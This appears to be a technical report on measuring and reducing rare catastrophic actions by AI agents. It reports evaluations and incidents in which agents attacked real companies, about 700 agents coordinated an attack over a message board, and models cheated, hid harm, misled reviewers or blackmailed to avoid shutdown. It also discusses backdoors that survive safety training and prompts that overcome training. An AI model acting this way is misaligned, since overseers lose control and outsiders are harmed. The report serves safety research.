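| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

These intervals are also too narrow, because the 19 actions were not independent. Most belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and other material online that later agents found and reused. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's actions included reusing an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Sol might have taken no seriously harmful actions if AISI had tested it alone.

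AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse. It had not told the agents what they could use the internet for. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes behaved the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed.

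AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, even though Mythos 5 was in both sets of tests. Much of the gap could come from the denominators, since every AISI run had an open connection. AISI's figure is good evidence that such behaviour was not rare for Mythos 5 under AISI's test conditions, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

### One model, two opposite results

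Simulated targets let evaluators give every run the same opportunity to fail without endangering outsiders. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

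The precision of these two percentages depends on the number of runs. If they came from 14 and 3 runs out of 48, for example, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, but Sol's true rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

OpenAI's own test ranked Sol and Astra the other way round. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a "honeypot", a test that tempts a model to misbehave. It measures how often the model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0.0%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for including this favourable comparison but leaving out the independent findings.

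Both results could be accurate, because a model may have learned to stay in scope in situations like the Hugging Face attack but not in others. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even within a single setting, a result of 0.0% is weak evidence if it comes from only a few runs.

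AISI also measures the broader category of cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly disallowed action to reach a goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Looking up a forbidden answer would count as cheating, so most of these cases may be far from catastrophic. The models often failed to admit cheating afterwards, so their own reports are a poor way to detect it.

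### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest example of correlated failures. It began in a cybersecurity evaluation, for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR's investigation, as summarised in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), some agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and noticed agents in other sandboxes. One opened a message board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

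The agents reached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production dataset-server workers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was the main driver of the attack.

The rate of harmful action in this incident depends heavily on the denominator. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. The attackers would be 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched if there were 20,000, and 0.8% if there were 90,000. A company deciding whether to repeat the evaluation might prefer to count one attack in one evaluation.

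Independent failures can't explain these numbers. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of joining an attack, there would be an 11% chance that at least one joined and a 0.7% chance that two or more did. It would be practically impossible for 700 to join. If the correlation between agents were 0.5, the 1,200 agents would provide about as much evidence as two independent runs.

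The agents shared the training that had encouraged them to cheat, but they also influenced each other through the board. Wang and colleagues tested this part of the incident in a sealed simulation with 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, 35 of which lacked a key they needed for their task. When a line in a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help there. When that line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

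In another version, the instructions forbade messaging other agents, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. That version also added a sentence about scoring, so the two posting rates aren't directly comparable. No agent obtained a key in the simulation, which wasn't meant to reproduce the escape from the sandbox. The simulation shows that a small detail shared by every run can move the rate from zero to nearly a third.

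Shared test environments can also cause different companies' models to fail for the same reason. Tom's Guide reports that Meta blamed a break-in by one of its models on a misconfiguration by Irregular, the partner also involved in Anthropic's incidents. The two companies' incidents are therefore not independent evidence about AI agents.

The conditions behind the Hugging Face attack also existed before anyone recorded an attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on June 27 that responders traced to agents using the message board. Staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. Nolan (2026) reports that another swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

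In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to find the official answers to nonexistent problems from Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, a deliberately impossible task, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website. Epoch AI then recorded 36,411 requests to a test address in three hours and more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation logs. A tally of harmful actions could count this as hundreds of attempts, 40 agents or one badly designed experiment. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not independently confirm this.

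### Everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. It based the tasks on more than 10 million real requests and filled each workspace with realistic and sometimes contradictory files. Twelve models attempted the tasks through five harnesses (the software that lets a model read files and take actions). Of 53,100 runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety requirement. Failure rates by model ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

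These failures vary in severity. In one task, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40% of runs, which could cost a business money if nobody caught it. In another, 80% of runs failed a requirement to keep a child's school pickup covered, but not mentioning the pickup was enough to fail. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure harm, so the 15.7% is a rate of broken requirements. Probably only a small share of those failures would be catastrophic in real life, but the share is unknown.

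The detector was another AI model, and Koc and colleagues compared a sample of its verdicts with human judgments. The annotators agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures it reported, but with 81 of the 84 safety passes. The detector reported failures on 6% of individual safety requirements. If these rates of agreement hold for all its verdicts, about 3.5 percentage points of that 6% would be real failures, and it would have missed failures on another 3.4% of requirements. The total of about 7% is close to the detector's own figure, but half of the real failures would be among the answers it marked safe. This correction is rough because the samples are small.

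Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness requirement, 9.9% failed a safety requirement. The median run took less than three minutes, so the results don't show how the risk grows over a task that lasts hours or days.

### Replaying reported incidents

For ROGUE-AI, the project behind the message-board simulation, Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents and built 108 simulations of 96 of them. In one simulation, a coding agent has to fix a bug during a period when changes are forbidden, and the software's tests use the same database as the live site. Running the tests deletes the live records, as reportedly happened to a customer of the software company Replit in July 2025.

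Each simulation had at least one incident version, and nearly all also had a control version without the hazard that reportedly caused the harm. Five current models caused that harm in 18–33% of incident runs and in at most 1% of control runs. In the database example, they deleted the records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. Software checked the final state of the files and records, so an agent could not hide a deletion by denying it.

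Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in at least one run of 89% of the 108 simulations. That figure includes 23 simulations in which only older or weaker models failed, and others in which the harm occurred after the researchers added turns or missing product details.

The 18–33% is the chance of harm when a known hazard is present. To get a per-task rate, it has to be multiplied by the share of tasks that contain such a hazard:

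rate = share of tasks with the hazard · chance of harm when it is present

The rate of seriously harmful actions from these hazards would stay below 1 in 10,000 only if the hazards appeared in fewer than about 1 in 1,800 tasks for the best of the five models, or 1 in 3,300 for the worst. ROGUE-AI doesn't measure how common the hazards are. They could appear every day at a firm whose tests always use the live database, and never at another firm.

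The control runs can't answer the question either. In one repeat experiment, agents caused no harm in 600 control runs, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5% at 95% confidence. The simulations were also short, with a median of 3 to 12 turns depending on the model, and the controls removed one hazard without including the others found in a real workplace.

Newer models and better safeguards reduced the harm. On 63 of the simulations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident runs, compared with 15–35% for the other five models. Those five models caused no harm in the simulations where agents needed a user's confirmation or software tracked where their data went. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of harm to 2%.

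### Incidents without denominators

By June 2026, METR had listed 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, but no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The list is useful evidence of how agents misbehave, but calculating how often they do so would also require the number of runs. The rate would be 1 in 10,000 if the 44 incidents came from 440,000 runs, and one in a million if they came from 44 million.

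METR's selection makes it harder still to work out a rate. It chose 18 incidents from its own tests because they were interesting, after finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and this split may reflect how much each company publishes. METR notes that companies may also have missed or withheld more serious cases. A list of discovered incidents is likely to leave out the best-concealed ones, so finding no successful concealment among the 44 is only weak evidence that it never happens.

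The same problem affects trends. Wang and colleagues found 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also gave them more work and journalists paid more attention to their failures. If the number of tasks grew tenfold, the rate of reported incidents per task would have fallen even though the number of reports more than doubled.

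Reports can also be wrong about the cause. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 incident records and found two that contradicted their sources. According to a headline in one of those two cases, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Other lists have similar limits. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 incidents kept by Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, so a recent month can look safer than it was. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, which a tester would need to match an incident to the right set of runs.

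Larger totals don't let us calculate how often agents take harmful actions either, because they don't include the number of tasks the agents performed. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data.

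Developers' logs could supply both the number of failures and the number of runs. AINews reports that OpenAI uses a model to monitor tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents and flag misbehaviour within 30 minutes. If 1 in 10,000 runs involved a catastrophic action, ten million runs would include about 1,000 of them. If those actions were independent and the monitor caught them all, OpenAI could measure the rate to within about 6%.

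## How far can training lower the rate, and can it rule the behaviour out?

A developer that finds harmful runs in its logs can train the model against them. It might then claim that the rate of harmful runs is lower, that the rate is below a limit such as 1 in 10,000, or that the training itself proves the rate is below that limit. Plenty of evidence shows that training makes common kinds of misbehaviour less frequent. Getting the rate of a rare action below a limit is harder because the model produces few examples to learn from, and proving that the rate is below the limit takes a separate test.

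### Ten examples in 100,000 runs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely after a good score and less likely after a bad one. A penalty can directly discourage a catastrophic action only if the agent takes that action during training and the detector flags it.

If an agent takes a catastrophic action in 1 of every 10,000 runs, then 100,000 training runs will contain about ten such actions on average, and usually between 4 and 17. A detector that catches 80% of them provides about eight examples for training. Training may still discourage the wrong actions in those eight runs, because a penalty given at the end of a run of 1,000 actions discourages all 1,000. Singling out the harmful action requires comparisons with other runs.

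The number of examples could also be zero. Developers often have a model attempt each training task many times, so the 100,000 runs might consist of 5,000 tasks with 20 attempts each. If the risk comes entirely from a trigger that appears in 1 task in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 tasks contains it.

Developers can't let an agent learn from real disasters either. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying can't tell them apart until it is too late. In a sandbox, developers can restore a database each time the agent deletes it, but the agent learns only about the dangers they thought to include.

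### A toy model of the penalty

A toy model shows how the shortage of examples slows training down. Suppose an agent makes one decision per run. With probability p it takes the catastrophic action and receives a penalty C, and otherwise it receives nothing. A number θ represents its preference for the catastrophic action, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training adjusts θ to raise the expected reward, −Cp, at a learning rate η. The average change in θ per run is

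−ηC · p(1 − p)

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The average change in p per run is therefore

−ηC · p²(1 − p)², or about −ηC · p² when p is small

The rate enters twice. The agent receives a penalty only when it takes the action, which happens with probability p, and each penalty removes a share of p instead of a fixed amount. If p₀ is the rate at the start, the rate after t runs is given by

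1/p = 1/p₀ + ηC · t

So 1/p grows linearly with training. The table assumes ηC = 0.1, which means that each penalised failure lowers p by about 10%.

| Reduction in the rate | Penalised failures needed | Training runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | about 23 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 23 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 23 | 900,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | about 23 | 9 million |

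Each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the last, because it requires the same 23 failures and they appear a tenth as often. Doubling the penalty halves these times, but each reduction still takes ten times as long as the one before. An enormous penalty could almost eliminate the action after one failure, but at a rate of 1 in 10,000 the first failure takes 10,000 runs on average to appear, and so large an update would probably damage other abilities.

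Real training can do better than the toy model because developers can choose inputs that make failure likely. If the agent fails on 10% of specially designed tasks, the first 1,000 runs supply up to about 100 examples of failure instead of an expected 0.1.

The agent may also learn from common, minor misbehaviour. Suppose it oversteps its instructions in some harmless way with probability q, starting at q₀, and that each penalty for this lowers its preference for the catastrophic action κ times as much as its preference for the minor one. If nothing else pushes p down, then

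p/p₀ = (q/q₀)^κ

With ηC = 0.1 again, cutting the minor misbehaviour from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes 99,000 runs. If the effect carries over fully to the catastrophic behaviour (κ = 1), a catastrophic rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to 1 in 1,000,000 over the same runs. If it carries over half as strongly (κ = 0.5), the rate falls to 1 in 100,000. If it doesn't carry over at all, direct penalties lower the rate only to about 1 in 20,000.

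How far a model generalises therefore matters more than the number of catastrophic examples, but is hard to predict. Plaut describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels with a coin at the far right. It learned to collect the coin about 95% of the time, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had earned full reward in training. Similarly, an office agent that always asks before deleting files may have learned to protect data, or only to ask when it sees a particular command.

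Developers could instead try to teach a general habit of stopping when unsure. Uncertainty comes up far more often than catastrophe, so they could train this habit with many more examples. Plaut and his collaborators tested a simple version without training, by telling 12 models in their prompts to quit risky tasks. As graded by a model on a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. These scores can't be converted into a failure rate.

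### Searching for failures

Adversarial training is the main method for finding inputs that make failure likely. A red team of people or other models looks for inputs on which the model fails. Someone confirms and labels the failures, and the developer trains the model on them. The red team then attacks the new version, and the cycle continues until failures become hard to find or the budget runs out.

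*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the method on a deliberately simple problem. One model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

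The attacks came in three rounds. Contractors first hand-wrote examples that fooled the classifier. A language model then paraphrased these to produce more. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier after each round.

They then tested it on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The final classifier missed two of these and accepted about 74,000 harmless snippets, so roughly 1 in 37,000 accepted snippets contained an injury. This shows, with 95% confidence, that the classifier met a limit of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary stories.

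However, adversarial training doesn't explain the low rate, because the original classifier also missed only two. The low rate came from a strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. These rejections hardly affected the quality of the stories, since the first model could write another continuation. But an office agent would be much harder to use if a safeguard blocked a quarter of its harmless actions.

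Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool on purpose. The average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. At that rate, a hundred people with the tool could still find about 1,800 failures in an eight-hour day. A classifier can therefore fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs and still take an attacker with the tool less than half an hour, on average, to fool.

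The experiment also shows how hard it is to measure further progress. The best classifier missed two injuries and the worst missed three, a difference that could easily be chance. Redwood would have needed about 2.4 million labelled snippets for each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misses from 1 in 50,000 snippets to 1 in 100,000.

Even a much larger search could miss catastrophic inputs. The Alignment Research Center gives three reasons: ordinary users may encounter situations the red team never considered, attackers may search with more resources than the red team had, and an intelligent system may deliberately behave well when it suspects it is in training. What a search finds also depends on the strategies used. Redwood's contractors tended to find borderline injuries, but the researchers found more blatant ones by using different strategies with the same tool.

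A larger red team helps with the first two problems, but not necessarily with a system that behaves well on purpose. Such a system would probably misjudge its situation occasionally, but a red team would be unlikely to see a mistake that happened once in a billion attempts. The Center therefore wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe without having to find an example.

### What training has achieved

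Recent results on common misbehaviour are encouraging. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes that several models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on software tests, lied or resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then wrote training examples and reinforcement learning tasks to reduce "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful acts of this kind by agents. Leike reports that the rate fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and had stayed there when he wrote.

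How low a rate "essentially 0" implies depends on the number of tests, since even 3,000 runs without blackmail would be compatible with a rate ten times the limit. The result also covers only one family of tests. Two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, broke into real companies during the 2026 cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic may have nearly eliminated blackmail in its tests without removing the tendency to do harm to complete a task.

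In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents research training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and tried them on a small model. The agents had about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor for each method and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

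The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once for each failure. The best methods beat the untrained baseline on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and mostly worked in longer conversations with an automated auditor. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. Gains from training against just one benchmark did not generalise, which suggests that developers need to train on varied examples of a failure.

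In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment in automated audits, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. A small, well-chosen set of examples can substantially improve behaviour that testers can provoke easily.

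These scores are much less impressive as evidence about rare failures. Chen and colleagues report the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If the score is the share of tests passed, a model that starts by failing 40% of them has to close 99.975% of the gap to a perfect score to reach a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, the full system of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Starting from a failure rate of 40%, that would leave rates of about 31% and 28%. This conversion is rough because the actual scores average several different measures.

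The benchmarks couldn't have confirmed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. They averaged about 200 test examples, so even with a perfect score, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 times the limit. Chen and colleagues also chose failures with plenty of room for improvement, requiring every model to score below 90% at the start. They acknowledge that agents have no benchmark to improve against when a failure is too new or rare, and that some failures may appear only in work that lasts days.

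Alongside the improvements, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Worse instruction-following would matter for an agent because many safeguards are instructions. Training against deception could, for example, make an agent more likely to ignore a rule against touching the live database. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, or whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

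### Does every action keep some probability?

Some people argue that training can never rule out a behaviour. They point out that at each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the standard formula never makes this probability exactly zero. Any series of commands therefore remains possible, including one that deletes a database.

This matters only if "rule out" means a probability of exactly zero. At a million tasks a day, a rate of 10⁻³⁰ per task would produce one failure in about 10²⁴ days. A positive probability can be arbitrarily small, so the argument doesn't show that agents must fail even once in a trillion tasks. Developers can also set the software to discard very unlikely words, which makes some outputs impossible.

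Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a stronger argument, that a suitable prompt can turn a tiny probability into a large one. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Before anyone enters a prompt, the bad component has a small weight α. Each sentence that is typical of the bad component counts as evidence for it, and on average multiplies its odds by at least e^β, where β measures how different the two components are. After n such sentences, its odds are at least roughly

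α · e^(βn)

The bad component becomes dominant once n exceeds about ln(1/α)/β. The full theorem gives a sufficient prompt length of

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β sentences

where ε is how close the model's behaviour has to come to that of the bad component. Because α appears inside a logarithm, reducing it makes little difference. With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, three sentences are enough if α is 1 in 10,000, and about seven if α is one in a trillion. On this model, training that makes bad behaviour 100 million times rarer costs an attacker about four extra sentences.

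Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. They estimated that a prompt of about three sentences should be enough to overcome its training, and its behaviour changed at a similar length. The theorem depends on strong assumptions, though. The bad component has to remain bad whatever the prompt, and the two components have to remain distinguishable as the text gets longer. Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a separately trained, badly behaved model as a substitute.

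Standard defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't remove the problem. If developers start every conversation with text that encourages good behaviour, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. If they generate many answers and select the best-behaved one, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Limiting prompt length could work in theory, but it is awkward for agents because they may have to read long files and web pages written by strangers.

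The theorem proves that a dangerous prompt exists, but the per-task rate also depends on how often agents encounter one. If attackers get such a prompt into 1 task in 100,000 and it always works, it adds only 1 in 100,000 to the rate. If they get it into 1 task in 5,000, that alone would put the agent over the limit. So even if training can't make the model immune, a firm could meet the limit by controlling what the agent reads or is allowed to do.

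### Behaviour that survives training

Training can also fail to remove behaviour that developers know about. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, and then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that the behaviour survived reinforcement learning from human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training.

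The toy model helps explain this. If the trigger doesn't appear during safety training, the agent doesn't misbehave, so training never penalises it. Training can then make the agent safer on every other input without changing its response to the trigger.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more accurately. Such a model would stop misbehaving on inputs that only resembled the trigger, so it would look safer to a red team that didn't know the exact trigger.

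Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so it is uncertain how much their result matters for ordinary agents. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the result as a lower bound on the difficulty, reasoning that unknown deception must be even harder to remove than known deception. But a behaviour carefully tied to one trigger may be harder to remove than a bad habit that an agent picked up by accident, because the habit is likely to show up in many situations and so be penalised more often. The experiment does show that a model can pass safety training and keep a dangerous behaviour.

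Penalties can hide misbehaviour even without a trigger. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 run in 1,000 and conceals it in a tenth of those cases. If training eliminates all the detectable cases but leaves the concealed ones, the detector will find no failures, but the true rate will still be 1 in 10,000. This can happen even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

Training may even make the hidden cases more common. If a harmful shortcut completes the task and the detector misses it, the agent receives a reward instead of a penalty. In the toy model, 1/p then falls steadily instead of rising. With a reward as strong as the penalty in the table, a shortcut that starts at 1 in 10,000 only doubles in frequency over the first 50,000 runs, but reaches 1 in 1,000 after 90,000 runs and 1 in 100 after 99,000. A developer who checks after 50,000 runs could easily dismiss the doubling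 as noise.

Developers can reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, as OpenAI did with the models behind the Hugging Face attack. In the study by Chen and colleagues, where agents did the research, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In eight of these, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned method. None became a method the study reported, but a reviewer that missed such cases would have rewarded them with a place on the leaderboard.

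### Will better training be enough?

Optimists point to how quickly models have improved. Leike says newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are considerably better aligned than those of early 2025, and considers the problem increasingly solvable but not solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, also judges most current models to be pretty well aligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control AI systems and thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He believes that international coordination and serious investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That is an estimate of the risk to humanity's future, so it can't be compared with a rate per task.

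The failure rate also has to fall at least as fast as use grows, or the number of failures will rise. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If the failure rate falls by a factor of five while the number of tasks grows by a factor of ten, the number of failures doubles. The damage could grow even faster if people also give agents more important work.

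The pessimistic case is about agents that can do years of original research. Nobody can list the right steps for such work in advance, so developers have to reward results and let the agent work out how to get them. Many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, so rewarding that behaviour doesn't determine which goal the agent adopts. During a long project, the agent would also learn new skills and discover options that never came up in training, some of them irreversible. If it had the wrong goal, its good record on shorter tasks would be poor evidence of what it would do next.

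CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently. But Plaut wrote that, to his knowledge, researchers had demonstrated this failure only in video games and had not studied it systematically in language models. Language models also learn a lot about human intentions from text, so they may be less likely to confuse a goal with something that merely accompanies it. The pessimistic argument identifies a way training could fail, but it doesn't establish how likely that failure is.

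Leike accepts part of it. He writes that developers are still working in "easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models do. He plans to build a model that is about as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then let it work on aligning more capable models. People would only have to check human-level research, which they can understand.

Whether this works depends on how well people can check the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the approach could fail even if the agents don't sabotage anything and appear to find a solution. Much alignment research involves judgments with no clear test of correctness, and people and agents may miss the same systematic errors. Developers would then trust a safety assessment that was wrong. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures with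 existing benchmarks. Their success is good evidence that the approach works for research that produces a clear score, but weaker evidence that it works for deciding whether a new kind of agent is safe.

### Why a trained model still needs a test

Suppose a developer sees ten failures in the first 100,000 training runs and none in the last 100,000. If the last 100,000 were an independent test, the rule of three would bound the failure rate at about 1 in 33,000. That bound doesn't apply because the model was changing throughout, so the runs came from many slightly different agents. The model had also been trained on those tasks, and trained to pass the same detector that counted the failures.

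Choosing among many trained models adds another bias. Chen and colleagues scored roughly 150 methods for each failure and note that the best score is too high on average, because some of it is luck.

Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping some tests separate. The agents trained against one set of benchmarks. The researchers then used a hidden benchmark to select from the leading methods, and made a final check with an automated audit they had not used in the selection. A developer could do the same for catastrophic actions by keeping some tasks and a detector out of training and selection. If the developer finds a failure on the reserved tasks and trains on it, the next version needs new tasks, and the count of clean runs restarts from zero.

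## Can a rate too low to observe be estimated?

A test of 29,956 runs with no failures can bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, but it can't distinguish an agent just under that limit from one a thousand times safer. Researchers have tried several methods of estimating such low rates from a few hundred or a few thousand runs. Most of these methods make the failure more common and then correct for the change. They can work well on events whose true rate researchers can calculate, such as a model using a particular word. None of the studies below applied them to an agent on a long task.

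### Making failures common, then correcting

In importance sampling, the tester runs an altered version of the agent that fails more often. Each run then gets a weight, which corrects for how much more or less likely the altered agent was to produce it. Let P(y) be the probability that the original agent produces run y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered agent does. Let F(y) be 1 if the run contains the catastrophic action and 0 if it doesn't. After N runs of the altered agent, the estimated rate is

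(1/N) · Σ F(y) · P(y)/Q(y)

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) it writes. The tester can multiply these probabilities over a whole run to get the model's part of P and Q. The environment's responses also have probabilities, but these cancel out if the environment responds to both agents the same way.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the altered agent fails in 10% of runs. If the alteration makes every kind of failure 1,000 times as likely, each failure has a weight of 1/1,000. A test of 1,000 runs produces about 100 failures, whose weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives the correct rate of about 1 in 10,000. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million runs to be as precise.

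In practice the weights are unequal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates the error into a part that comes from having few failures and a part that comes from uneven weights. If r is the share of altered runs that fail, and V is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean, then

(relative error)² = (1 − r + V) / (r · N)

With equal weights, V is 0 and the error is the 10% above. If the weights' standard deviation is three times their mean, V is 9, the error rises to 31%, and the tester needs 11,000 runs instead of 1,000 to bring it back to 10%. An altered agent that fails every time can therefore give a less accurate estimate than one that fails in a tenth of its runs, if it fails in a way that the original agent rarely would.

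### Failures that the altered agent never reaches

Suppose half of the original agent's failures are deleted databases and half are payments to the wrong account. The altered agent deletes databases in 10% of its runs but never pays the wrong account. After 1,000 runs, the estimate will be about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. The weights are equal and the calculated error is still 10%, so the tester cannot tell from the results that half of the failures are missing.

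The outcome is hardly better if the altered agent makes a wrong payment once in a million runs. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test. But 999 tests out of 1,000 contain no wrong payment and give about 1 in 20,000, which is half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single wrong payment has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 5%, which is 500 times the true rate.

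### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Multilevel splitting can use the agent unchanged. It breaks the failure into stages that are each common enough to observe, and multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose an agent can destroy a live database only by finding its password, connecting to it, entering a deletion command, and doing so when no backup exists. If one run in ten gets through each stage, the rate is

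1/10 · 1/10 · 1/10 · 1/10 = 1 in 10,000

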